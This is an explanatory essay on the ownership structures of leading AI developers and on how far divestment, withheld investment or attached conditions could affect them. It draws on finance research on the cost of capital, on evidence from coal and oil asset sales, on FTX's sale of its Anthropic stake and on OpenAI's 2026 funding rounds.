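# Who Owns Frontier AI Developers, and How That Ownership Limits Divestment

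## Who owns the leading AI developers, and what divestment asks of them

Divestment means selling a holding, or refusing to buy one, because of what the company does rather than the holding's expected return. Churches, universities and pension funds have divested from tobacco makers, fossil fuel producers and companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some campaigners now propose divesting from them because several say they are working toward superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. An investor who objects to that pursuit has to ask which of its holdings it could sell and who would be affected by the sale.

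Proponents of divestment as a way to stigmatize a company mostly want to change the company's standing. Selling shares does not take money from the company, because another investor buys them. But when a respected university announces that it will not profit from an activity, it puts that activity in the same class as tobacco. The stigma may then influence engineers choosing an employer, customers, and legislators who would otherwise see proposing limits as politically risky. On this account, the public announcement matters more than the sale, which mainly shows that the seller is sincere. For this to work, the institution must have an investment to give up, or at least a real chance of buying one, and someone with influence over the company must care about the institution's decision.

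### Shares, markets and kinds of investor

A company gets money from its shares only in the primary market, where it sells new ones. Anthropic did this when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares with one another and the company receives nothing. Somebody who bought Anthropic stock on the Nasdaq a week after the listing paid the previous holder. Private companies' shares also trade in secondary markets, though these are thinner and harder to enter. One example is Forge Global's marketplace, where investors register to buy and sell shares in private companies (Forge Global, *Anthropic stock*).

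A strategic investor wants something besides a financial return, such as a customer for its chips, access to models or national influence. Microsoft is the clearest example. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft would presumably consider that revenue before deciding whether to sell its OpenAI shares.

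It is also a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centers. The other most important hyperscalers are Amazon and Google, which both own part of Anthropic and rent computing power to it.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. One example is Singapore's GIC, which backs Anthropic and has Anthropic's May funding announcement on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

Venture capital adds another layer between the saver and the company. The firm that runs a venture fund and picks its investments is the general partner. The pension fund, endowment or other institution that supplies the money is a limited partner, and it normally has no say over individual deals. If a university endowment puts money into a fund at Altimeter Capital, one of the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round, Altimeter decides whether that money goes to an AI developer, and the university learns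 of the decision afterward.

Non-voting shares give their owners a claim on profits but no vote on ordinary company matters. All the Anthropic stock that Amazon and Google owned when the company listed was non-voting, according to Lichtenberg's reading of the final prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells shares to the public.

### OpenAI's ownership since October 2025

Until late 2025, OpenAI's investors did not hold ordinary shares. *OpenAI が辿るビジネスの変遷* (阿部, 2026), a history of the company's business and financing, describes how OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a for-profit arm under it, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft's total investment later passed $13 billion. In return, it reportedly had a claim on roughly 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent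 stake*.

The recapitalization of October 2025 changed who holds which claims on the company and replaced this structure with shares. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI valued Microsoft's holding after the change at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent "on an as-converted diluted basis". This basis counts every security that could become a share as if it already had, and includes the holdings of employees, investors and the Foundation. Without OpenAI's then recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent. The Foundation held about $130 billion, or 26 percent at the same valuation. Employees and other investors, including SoftBank, held the remaining 47 percent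 or so.

Microsoft therefore owned slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation did, but only the Foundation appoints the board. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) makes this point central to its account of what each stake buys. Fortune reports that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. The deal also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership. Under the old terms, OpenAI would have found it harder to raise much of the outside money it has taken since.

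Two state attorneys general also influenced the result. Delaware's issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, said his office would not oppose the plan in court. Bonta told Fortune that his office had first secured concessions on safety, on the use of charitable assets and on keeping OpenAI in California. The state officials obtained those concessions through their legal powers, not by owning shares.

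The October 2025 percentages are now out of date, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new shares since. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a round that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. The round reached $122 billion in March, by 阿部's figures, which makes about $852 billion afterward. If every dollar arrives at that price, the new shares amount to 122/852, or 14.3 percent of the company, and each older holding shrinks in proportion:

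- Microsoft: 27% × 730/852 ≈ 23.1%
- OpenAI Foundation: 26% × 730/852 ≈ 22.3%

Both numbers are estimates, and probably a little low. Microsoft also invested in the 2026 round, so it will have made up some of the loss. The Foundation holds rights to further shares, which were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of its $140.2 billion of equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

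The date of a reported share also matters, because some of the money came in installments. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to pay $30 billion in three equal parts, and its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives an expected holding of about 13 percent after all three. Microsoft reported its own share as about 27 percent in its accounts for the quarter to 31 March 2026, the day before SoftBank's first payment was due. SoftBank made the second payment on 1 July with borrowed money and planned the last for 1 October, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

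By the same arithmetic, Amazon would own about 5.9 percent for its $50 billion and the chip company Nvidia about 3.5 percent for its $30 billion, if both pay in full. Another round was still open at the start of December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had extended the deadline for raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That round would dilute existing holders by only about another 1.6 percent. Outsiders have to estimate these stakes because private companies, unlike listed ones, do not have to disclose their large shareholders at regular intervals.

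### Listed, private, or part of something larger

OpenAI has prepared to list its shares but has not done so. In June 2026 it said it had submitted a confidential S-1, the draft registration document US companies file before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company said a listing "may be a while" because some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company. SiliconANGLE (2026), however, wrote at the time that a listing was likely by the end of the year. In early December the company was still seeking private funding.

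Anthropic submitted its own draft IPO filing a week before OpenAI announced one, and it went on to list. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* confirms that its Class A shares have traded on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November 2026. Descriptions of Anthropic as "privately held" that were accurate in October are therefore out of date, and similar changes have made much of the writing about who could divest from what out of date too.

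xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also used to be a separate private business. It now belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk founded, and SpaceX itself listed in June 2026. The final prospectus, dated 12 June, set out a sale of $75.0 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An investor who objects to xAI's models can therefore sell only by selling rockets and satellites along with them. The ties do not stop there. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for the use of its AI supercomputers, SiliconANGLE reported from SpaceX's filing, so a SpaceX shareholder earns something from Anthropic's growth as well as from xAI's.

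Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no shares of its own. Meta builds its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta have both traded on the stock market for well over a decade, and the founders of both hold shares with extra votes.

China has versions of each arrangement. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a large listed internet company. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and had no known outside shareholders through 2025.

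The table gives the position in December 2026. Where a percentage is older than that, the cell carries its date.

| Developer | Listed or private | Largest outside owners | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft filing in June 2026 | Microsoft, 27% in October 2025 (about 23% after the March 2026 round, by estimate); SoftBank, about 13% once it has paid in full; Amazon, about 6% on the same condition | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board; it held 26% in October 2025 (about 22% now, by estimate) |
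| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Amazon, 14.6%, and Google, 13.4%, at listing; all non-voting | Seven co-founders, through a single special share; a trust elects most of the directors |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | In SpaceX: Google and Fidelity, just under 10% between them in 2015, diluted since | Elon Musk, who had most of SpaceX's votes before the listing |
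| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, listed since 2004 | In Alphabet: fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, under 10% each (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes (2025) |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Vanguard and BlackRock, under 10% each (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes (2025) |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Widely spread | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most of the directors |
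| DeepSeek | Private | None known through 2025 | Liang Wenfeng, who also founded High-Flyer |

Some of these developers are private, some are publicly listed but controlled by their founders, and some are parts of much larger companies. In nearly every row, those who supplied most of the outside money are not in charge. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that the big technology companies have deliberately stopped short of control because controlling stakes would "raise red flags". Siegler also reads the stakes as hedges on those companies' own AI work. If that is right, Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares partly in case their own models lose to competitors, and this gives them a reason to keep the shares that has little to do with next year's return.

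Divestment is awkward for an ordinary institution because the business it objects to is a small part of what it owns. A pension fund with a broad index fund already holds Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta, and through them small stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI's recapitalization closed, Microsoft's stake in it was worth about $135 billion, and Microsoft itself was worth a little over $4 trillion. A fund that sold $100 of Microsoft stock to avoid owning OpenAI was therefore selling about $3.40 of OpenAI and $96.60 of office software, cloud computing, games and other businesses. The fund could still sell and explain why, but Microsoft's management would have some reason to think the sale concerned a peripheral part of its business, even though that part now brings in a tenth of the revenue.

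A direct holding in OpenAI or Anthropic is much more concentrated, but until November 2026 most institutions that might want to divest had no easy way to own one. Anthropic's listing has changed that only for its own shares, which a university can now buy, decline to buy, or sell publicly.

### Five ways to apply pressure

By divestment, most people mean selling existing shares. Only shareholders can do this, and they sell to other investors on the secondary market, so any harm to the company is indirect. The usual argument is that divestment raises the company's cost of capital, the return investors require before they will fund it. If enough shareholders sell and the price falls, the company must give up a larger stake for each dollar it raises later. The counterargument is that other investors buy those shares and may welcome the discount.

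Withholding new money affects the primary market, where the company itself would have received the cash. This matters most for a developer that spends more than it earns and must keep raising money. OpenAI's unfinished December round is the obvious place to look for an effect, though investors may hesitate because of the $1.25 trillion valuation rather than any view on superintelligence. Here too, another fund can replace an investor who declines.

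An investor can also attach binding conditions to its money. Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI, for example, limited how OpenAI could raise capital, and the limit held for six years until the two sides agreed to remove it. Those terms protected Microsoft's commercial position. It is harder to say whether any investor has had both the bargaining power and the desire to get comparable terms on safety, or on what a developer may build.

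Shareholders can change a company's decisions by voting only if their shares carry votes and they hold enough of them. At Meta, outside shareholders can put a proposal on the ballot, but the founder can outvote them. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic stock. OpenAI's board answers to a foundation, and investors do not elect the foundation's directors. A vote that is certain to lose can still embarrass a company through the publicity it attracts.

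Damaging a reputation is the only one of the five open to people with no shares to sell or vote and no money to invest, and campaigners can target an investor as easily as a developer. It works only if the target cares what its critics think. A university may care a good deal because it answers to students and donors. SoftBank would be hard to shame for pursuing artificial superintelligence (ASI), because its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said in a press release that the group's latest $30 billion investment in OpenAI was a way of "advancing our own ASI strategy".

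## What selling existing shares does to a company

Selling existing shares leaves a developer's cash untouched, so it can change what the developer builds only indirectly. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* accepted for publication in 2025, finance professors Jonathan Berk of Stanford and Jules van Binsbergen of the Wharton School describe two ways this could happen. The new shareholders might push the company in a better direction than the old ones did, or the sale might make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Berk and van Binsbergen expect little from a change of shareholders, since people who sell out of conscience probably care more than the people who buy from them. Most of their work is about the second route, the cost of capital.

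### From a sale to an abandoned project

Suppose investors expect a company to pay $10 a share every year indefinitely, and want a return of 8 percent a year for the risk of owning it. They will pay $125 for a share, because $10 is 8 percent of $125. Some shareholders then object to the company and sell. The other investors already own as much of it as they want at $125, so the sellers have to accept less. If the price settles at $123.46, a buyer earns 8.1 percent on the same $10. The company's cost of capital has risen by a tenth of a percentage point, or 10 basis points.

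The company's managers now need a higher return from new projects. A data center that costs $1 billion and earns $80.5 million a year is worth about $1.006 billion to investors who want an 8 percent return, so building it makes the shareholders richer. If investors want 8.1 percent, it is worth about $994 million, which is less than it costs, so the managers should not build it. Over time the company grows more slowly than it otherwise would, while companies that the objectors prefer can raise money more cheaply and grow faster.

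Economists mostly accept this reasoning but disagree about how much the price changes. The size matters because a very small change would leave nearly every project worth building.

### How far the cost of capital moves

Berk and van Binsbergen start from the capital asset pricing model, the textbook account in which investors like high returns, dislike risk and trade freely. If all investors are alike, each holds a slice of the whole market. The extra return they demand over a safe asset is the market risk premium, historically about 6 percent a year. If people with a fraction γ (gamma) of all wealth refuse to hold a group of targeted firms that makes up a share V of the market's value, the remaining investors must take on the objectors' portion. The share of their money in the targeted firms rises from V to V/(1 − γ), an increase of V × γ/(1 − γ).

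This leaves their portfolios less balanced, and they want compensation. The amount depends on how closely the targeted stocks move with the others. The objectors have used their money to buy other stocks from the remaining investors, so the two sides have in effect swapped one set of shares for another. If both sets always rose and fell together, the swap would not change anyone's risk and nobody would need a discount. With a correlation of ρ (rho) between them, other stocks can offset all but a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variation in the targeted ones. Investors require extra return only for that fraction. Multiplying these pieces gives the approximation:

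rise in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Strictly, this is the rise for targeted firms relative to other firms, and it assumes that both groups of stocks are about equally volatile.

In Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline, the targeted companies are the large American ones that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its socially screened FTSE4Good index. They make up 27 percent of market value, and their correlation with the companies in the index was 0.93 over five years. Berk and van Binsbergen set γ at 2 percent, the share of mutual fund money in funds with environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. The result is 6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²), which they give as 0.44 basis points. With an 8 percent hurdle, a rise of that size would stop the $1 billion data center only if the center were going to earn between $80.00 million and $80.04 million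 a year.

Estimates of γ vary widely. Industry groups that promote this kind of investing put it as high as 33 percent, which gives 10.6 basis points in the formula. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a stricter definition of a targeted firm, counting only companies that no socially conscious mutual fund held. The table compares their cases with two hypothetical ones for AI.

| Case | Targeted share of market (V) | Objectors' share of wealth (γ) | Correlation (ρ) | Rise in basis points |
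|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, baseline | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, stricter definition of targeted firms | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, highest estimate of objectors | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Hypothetical: AI developers only | 5% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Hypothetical: AI developers with their cloud and chip backers | 25% | 10% | 0.90 | 3.2 |

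The hypothetical for AI developers makes one generous assumption, that a tenth of all wealth divests, but the rise is still only 1.7 basis points. On the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, an extra 1.7 basis points is about $11 million a year, compared with annualized revenue that had just passed $47 billion. Adding the cloud and chip companies to the targets makes V five times as large but less than doubles the effect, because a broader group of companies moves more closely with the rest of the market and its shares are easier for other investors to absorb.

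Volatility could matter more. The full version of the formula multiplies the result by the ratio of the targeted stocks' variance to the market's. If AI developers' shares are twice as volatile as the market, that ratio is four, and 1.7 basis points becomes 6.8. That is larger than most of the effects in the table, but still less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview about an earlier draft, Berk said 86 percent of investors would have to object to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point. The published baseline implies about 82 percent, and the hypothetical for AI developers implies about 87 percent. A campaign that could persuade that many investors could presumably also get laws passed.

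Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in actual stock prices. Vanguard runs the world's largest social index fund, which tracks the FTSE4Good US index, so it buys companies that join the index and sells those that leave. Using the index's holdings from 2002 to 2021 and quarterly stock returns, they measured how much a company's price changed in the quarter it joined or left. Joining raised the price by an estimated 24 basis points, about a quarter of one percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. To convert a price change into a change in the cost of capital, they divided it by the stock's duration, roughly the average number of years an investor waits for the money. With a duration of 20 years, a price change of 24 basis points would mean a change of 1.2 basis points in the annual cost of capital.

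The test result fits the formula, but it is weak evidence about a large boycott. Vanguard's fund held about $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth $50 trillion, so almost any theory would predict the small effect it had. Berk and van Binsbergen have to rely on the model to estimate what would happen if a tenth or a third of investors refused to hold a company.

### Evidence that prices move more

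The best-known evidence on the other side comes from "sin stocks", the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that pension plans and other institutions under social pressure hold fewer of these shares than mutual funds and hedge funds do, and that fewer analysts follow them. They also found that sin stocks had higher expected returns than comparable stocks, which means a higher cost of capital for the companies, as divestment campaigners would hope. Neglect by investors may not explain all of this difference, though. Tobacco companies faced lawsuits that could bankrupt them, and investors demand higher returns for taking that risk. Hong and Kacperczyk list litigation risk, which social disapproval makes worse, as part of the explanation. Sin stocks have also faced decades of disapproval from a large group of institutions, which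 is much stronger pressure than a change in one index.

Many investors follow an index, have a mandate that limits them or trade little, so they don't swap one stock for another as readily as investors do in Berk and van Binsbergen's model, where a tiny inducement is enough. Using data on investors' holdings, van der Beck (2022) estimated in *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* that each dollar moving from the general market into sustainable funds raised the total value of green stocks by 40 cents. The figure would be close to zero if stocks were near-perfect substitutes.

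Van der Beck studied money flowing toward favored companies, so applying the number to sales of AI stock is speculative. As a rough guide, if objectors sold $100 billion of shares in Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI and the same ratio held in reverse, the three companies' combined value would fall by $40 billion. That is just under 1 percent of the about $4.3 trillion they were worth at their listings or last completed rounds, though much more than the formula predicts for a sale of that size. But Anthropic's shares fell 9 percent on their second day of trading, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, and its managers would have trouble detecting a 1 percent drop.

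A 2001 theoretical model by Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner supports a lower threshold. In the model, green investors avoid polluting companies, so the remaining shareholders bear more risk and the polluters' share prices fall. Green investors will hold a polluter's shares again if it pays to clean up. With realistic numbers, some polluters start to reform once green investors control more than about 20 percent of funds. This is far below 80 percent mainly because polluters weigh the fall in share price against the cost of reform, and pollution controls cost little relative to the value of a factory. A company whose investors are paying for a chance at superintelligence would have to give up much more. By the same reasoning, divestment is more likely to achieve modest demands, such as outside safety testing, which a developer could meet for a small part of its budget.

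### Companies with few possible buyers

All of these models describe a stock market in which anyone willing to hold the targeted shares can buy them. OpenAI's shares are harder to get, and so were Anthropic's until November 2026. If only a few hundred funds can buy a private company's shares, γ should measure the objectors' portion of those funds' money rather than of all wealth. If funds with half of that money refuse to buy, γ/(1 − γ) in the hypothetical for AI developers goes from 0.11 to 1, and the rise grows from 1.7 to about 15 basis points.

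Even that may be too low, because the formula also assumes that every buyer owns a broad mix of other stocks and cares only about the risk those stocks can't offset. A venture fund with a tenth of its money in one developer is badly exposed if that developer fails, so it will want a discount for more of the risk than the formula's 1 − ρ² term covers. A large block may therefore sell for noticeably less than it would on Nasdaq, especially if the seller is in a hurry.

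However, the share price affects a private company less directly, because its shares have no daily price on a public exchange. The company negotiates a price with investors each time it raises money, and a low-priced sale between two outsiders affects that price only if those investors use it as a guide. Such a sale may matter more to employees, who often receive part of their pay in shares. The model's estimate of the return that investors require may also be far off for strategic investors such as Microsoft.

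A private company can often refuse a buyer. This leaves fewer potential buyers and could push the price down, but it also lets the founders keep out anyone who might cause trouble, including an activist who wants to buy shares and press for restraint.

### Who buys what objectors sell

In public markets, the sellers' shares seem to go to smaller and less visible holders. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2023) found in *Green Tilts* that the largest American institutions increasingly favor green stocks, while smaller institutions and households increasingly hold the brown ones. Most institutions that divest sell only part of a holding.

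Researchers can't easily tell from share trades whether a new owner behaves worse than the old one. They have learned more from coal plants and oil fields, where they can follow a physical asset from one owner to the next and measure its emissions. In most of these cases a company sold a whole plant or field, so the buyer gained control of it. Someone who buys a few million shares of Anthropic does not gain control of the company.

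The most pessimistic finding comes from *Out of sight, out of mind* (Berg, Ma and Streitz, 2024), which examined how companies around the world cut their reported carbon emissions. Large companies, mostly European, responded to investor pressure by selling polluting assets to companies that attract less attention, which made the sellers look cleaner. Berg, Ma and Streitz found no sign that the sellers did more to cut emissions in other ways. They estimate that sales since the 2015 Paris climate agreement have moved assets emitting 369 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, largely from Europe to the rest of the world.

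*Transferred Emissions*, by the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, shows the same shift in five years of oil and gas deals. Transfers from listed to private companies outnumbered transfers in the other direction by 64 percent. Deals that moved assets away from companies with environmental commitments rose from 10 percent of the total in 2018 to 15 percent in 2021. The group warns that private owners disclose less and may take less care, but counts of deals can't establish that emissions rose after a sale.

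Darmouni and Zhang (2024), in *Brown Capital (Re)Allocation*, linked the verified emissions of every coal plant in the European Union from 2015 to 2022 to the firms that owned the plants and to those firms' shareholders. Private investors' share of coal emissions doubled, rising by 12 percentage points, while the share held by investors in listed companies fell by 9 points and the share held by states fell by 3. It looks at first as though listed companies sold their coal plants to private ones.

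Darmouni and Zhang then separated the two ways an owner's share of coal emissions can shrink, by selling plants or by running them less. Listed companies' share fell entirely because they closed plants or cut output. The sales came from state owners, and in the largest, the Swedish state utility Vattenfall sold its German plants to a private firm, EPH. Such sales cut the combined share of local and foreign governments from 27 to 14 percent. National governments' share rose from 19 to 28 percent because they were the slowest to reduce output at their plants.

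Governments sometimes bought coal assets too. In 2022 and 2023, Germany spent about $8 billion and Poland about $4 billion buying them from listed companies, to protect jobs and the electricity supply. In Darmouni and Zhang's model of these choices, nearly half of the generating units that listed companies retire would be possible targets for nationalization. Emissions in the model fall further when buyers have trouble raising money, because a plant that nobody can afford to buy is more likely to close. Coal plants were also losing money to cheaper sources of power, so their owners had less to lose by closing them. AI developers are growing fast, so an owner would almost always do better to sell than to close the company. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset might also buy what other investors sell, as Germany and Poland did with coal.

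Private owners can also make a plant cleaner. In *Private Equity and Gas Emissions*, Bai and Wu (2026) studied 1,340 American fossil fuel power plants from 2003 to 2021, including 137 that private equity firms bought out for the first time. They matched 102 of these with a similar plant in the same state that had not had such a buyout. After a buyout, carbon dioxide per unit of electricity fell by 4.2 percent relative to the matched plant, while the amount of electricity produced did not change significantly.

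Nearly all of the improvement came from burning less fuel for the same output, which saved the new owners money. Fuel costs per unit of electricity fell by 7.3 percent, while spending on pollution control hardly changed. When the buyer was a private equity firm that had declared a preference for ESG investments, carbon dioxide fell about three times as much as at plants bought by other private equity firms, and emission controls on nitrogen oxides also improved.

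Bai and Wu compare their result with two others. Duchin, Gao and Xu studied polluting factories sold mainly by one industrial company to another, and found that pollution did not fall after the sale. Bellon found that private equity owners of oil and gas companies reduced toxic pollution where they risked paying for the damage and let it rise elsewhere.

These studies disagree about harm partly because they measure different things. Berg and colleagues add up the emissions that moved to new owners, whereas Bai and Wu measure what each plant emitted per unit of electricity before and after a sale. A transfer of 369 million tons could leave total emissions higher, lower or the same. The studies that observe behavior after a sale suggest that new owners reduce harm when doing so is profitable or when they already wanted to.

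This is only partly reassuring for AI developers. Cheaper training is the closest equivalent to a power plant burning less fuel, and a profit-seeking owner has every reason to pursue it, but it also makes more capable models affordable. Safety tests that delay a product are more like pollution controls, and the power plant evidence gives little reason to expect a new owner to pay for them voluntarily. A buyer with a small stake or non-voting shares could not change the company's policy in either direction.

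### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

In 2024 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, sold its entire stake in the company. FTX and its sister firm Alameda had invested $500 million in 2021. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the administrators who took it over needed cash to repay its customers. They had no objection to AI, so the sale could not stigmatize anyone, but it gives an idea of how easily a private developer's shares can be sold.

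FTX's original stake of 13.5 percent had shrunk to around 8 percent as Anthropic sold new shares to others. The shares were of a class that carried no votes, cryptonewz (2024) reported, and an attempt to sell them in June 2023 had not gone through. A bankruptcy court gave permission for a new attempt in February 2024. The administrators sold the shares in two batches:

- In March 2024 they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, took 16.6 million of them for $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists funds that Fidelity manages as buying a further $44 million.
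- A little over two months later they sold the remaining 15 million shares, again at $30, for about $452 million. The largest buyer was G Squared, a venture capital firm, which paid about $135 million, Bitcoinist reported. More than a dozen other funds and investment companies took the rest.

The sales raised about $1.34 billion in total. In February, Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* had valued the holding at around $1.4 billion, based on an $18 billion valuation Anthropic had sought two months earlier. The administrators therefore got within about 5 percent of the going price for a very large block of shares, even though every buyer knew it was a forced sale. DAMAC, a Dubai property group that paid $50 million in the March sale, had only a couple of hours to decide on its bid.

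They managed this even though some buyers could not take part. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, and its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Block. The company's founders could reject a proposed investor but did not run the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Excluding Saudi money might have lowered the price if few others had wanted the shares, but Abu Dhabi's purchase alone accounted for more than a third of the total.

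The Ford Foundation, one of the largest American charities, also bought some of the shares, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It is unlike the indifferent profit-seekers that Berk and van Binsbergen have in mind, and is the sort of institution that a divestment campaign would hope to recruit as a seller.

FTX's sale of its shares seems to have changed very little at Anthropic. The company received none of the $1.34 billion, and the buyers got no votes they could use to change its policies. Its later fundraising shows no sign of damage. In September 2025 it raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a significant investor, a kind of backer it had previously passed over, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into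 AI* (2025). Its May 2026 round valued it at $965 billion, more than 50 times the valuation at which FTX sold. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have been worth if FTX had kept its shares, but with growth that large, a few basis points on the cost of capital would be impossible to detect.

The sellers gave up much more. Just before Anthropic's listing, Grigera Naón put the buyers' combined gain at about $35 billion, or roughly 26 times what they had paid. At that rate, a university that had sold $10 million of Anthropic stock for ethical reasons in 2024 would have missed about $250 million in gains. Its trustees would have had to defend that loss to students and donors while Anthropic kept raising money as before.

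## Refusing new money, or attaching conditions to it

Investors who refuse to buy new shares can leave the company short of cash. The company usually needs the money by a certain date and gets none until investors sign. Before signing, an investor can ask for a lower price, a seat on the board or limits on what the company does, and the company must agree or find another investor. Investors can also pay in installments, called tranches, and make the later ones depend on steps the company has yet to take.

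Most of this leverage ends when the investor signs. In February 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI $35 billion if it met certain conditions, on top of $15 billion Amazon was about to pay. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) allowed either side to ask a court to order the other to complete the deal, and Amazon guaranteed payment by the subsidiary buying the shares. If protesters had convinced Amazon's managers in April that the investment was wrong, Amazon would still have had to pay once OpenAI met the conditions.

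### The $122 billion round of March 2026

OpenAI (2026) closed its largest funding round on 31 March with $122 billion of "committed capital". Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised most of it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Suppose every other investor had refused and nobody had taken their place:

- Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank: $50 billion + $30 billion + $30 billion = $110 billion
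- Missing: $122 billion − $110 billion = $12 billion, or 9.8 percent of the round

OpenAI was bringing in $2 billion of revenue a month, so it would have lost the equivalent of six months' revenue. That would have hurt, but the remaining $110 billion would still have been far more than it had ever raised at once.

The investors a campaign might reach supplied less than $12 billion. That $12 billion includes Microsoft's investment and more than $3 billion that individuals put in through their banks. This leaves less than $9 billion for about two dozen institutions, an average of less than $400 million each. They include BlackRock, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the office that invests the University of California's money. The University of California is probably the easiest of them to influence, since it answers to students, staff and state politicians. If it invested an average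 amount, its refusal would have removed about 0.3 percent of the round. Amazon's refusal would have cut the round to $72 billion.

The smaller investors mattered more in the short run, because much of the big companies' money came later. Amazon owed only $15 billion on 31 March, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). SoftBank paid its first $10 billion a day later with borrowed money, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The two had promised $80 billion but had to pay only $25 billion at once. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) criticized the headlines about the round for missing this.

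If the smaller investors had all stayed away, OpenAI might have had to borrow or slow its spending, but probably only for a few months. Amazon had paid its whole $50 billion by the beginning of August, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026).

### The round that was slow to fill

In September 2026 OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the valuation, and OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion in October, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn*. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, and OpenAI wanted investors to sign by the end of October.

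Investors sent OpenAI the first $11 billion on 6 November. Up to $9 billion more could follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At the start of December, OpenAI was still looking for the rest. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

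The investors who objected to the price got OpenAI's valuation cut by 11 percent, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, within a few weeks. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would now have to sell 2.3 percent of itself (30/1,280) instead of 2.1 percent (30/1,430), which costs the existing owners about $3 billion.

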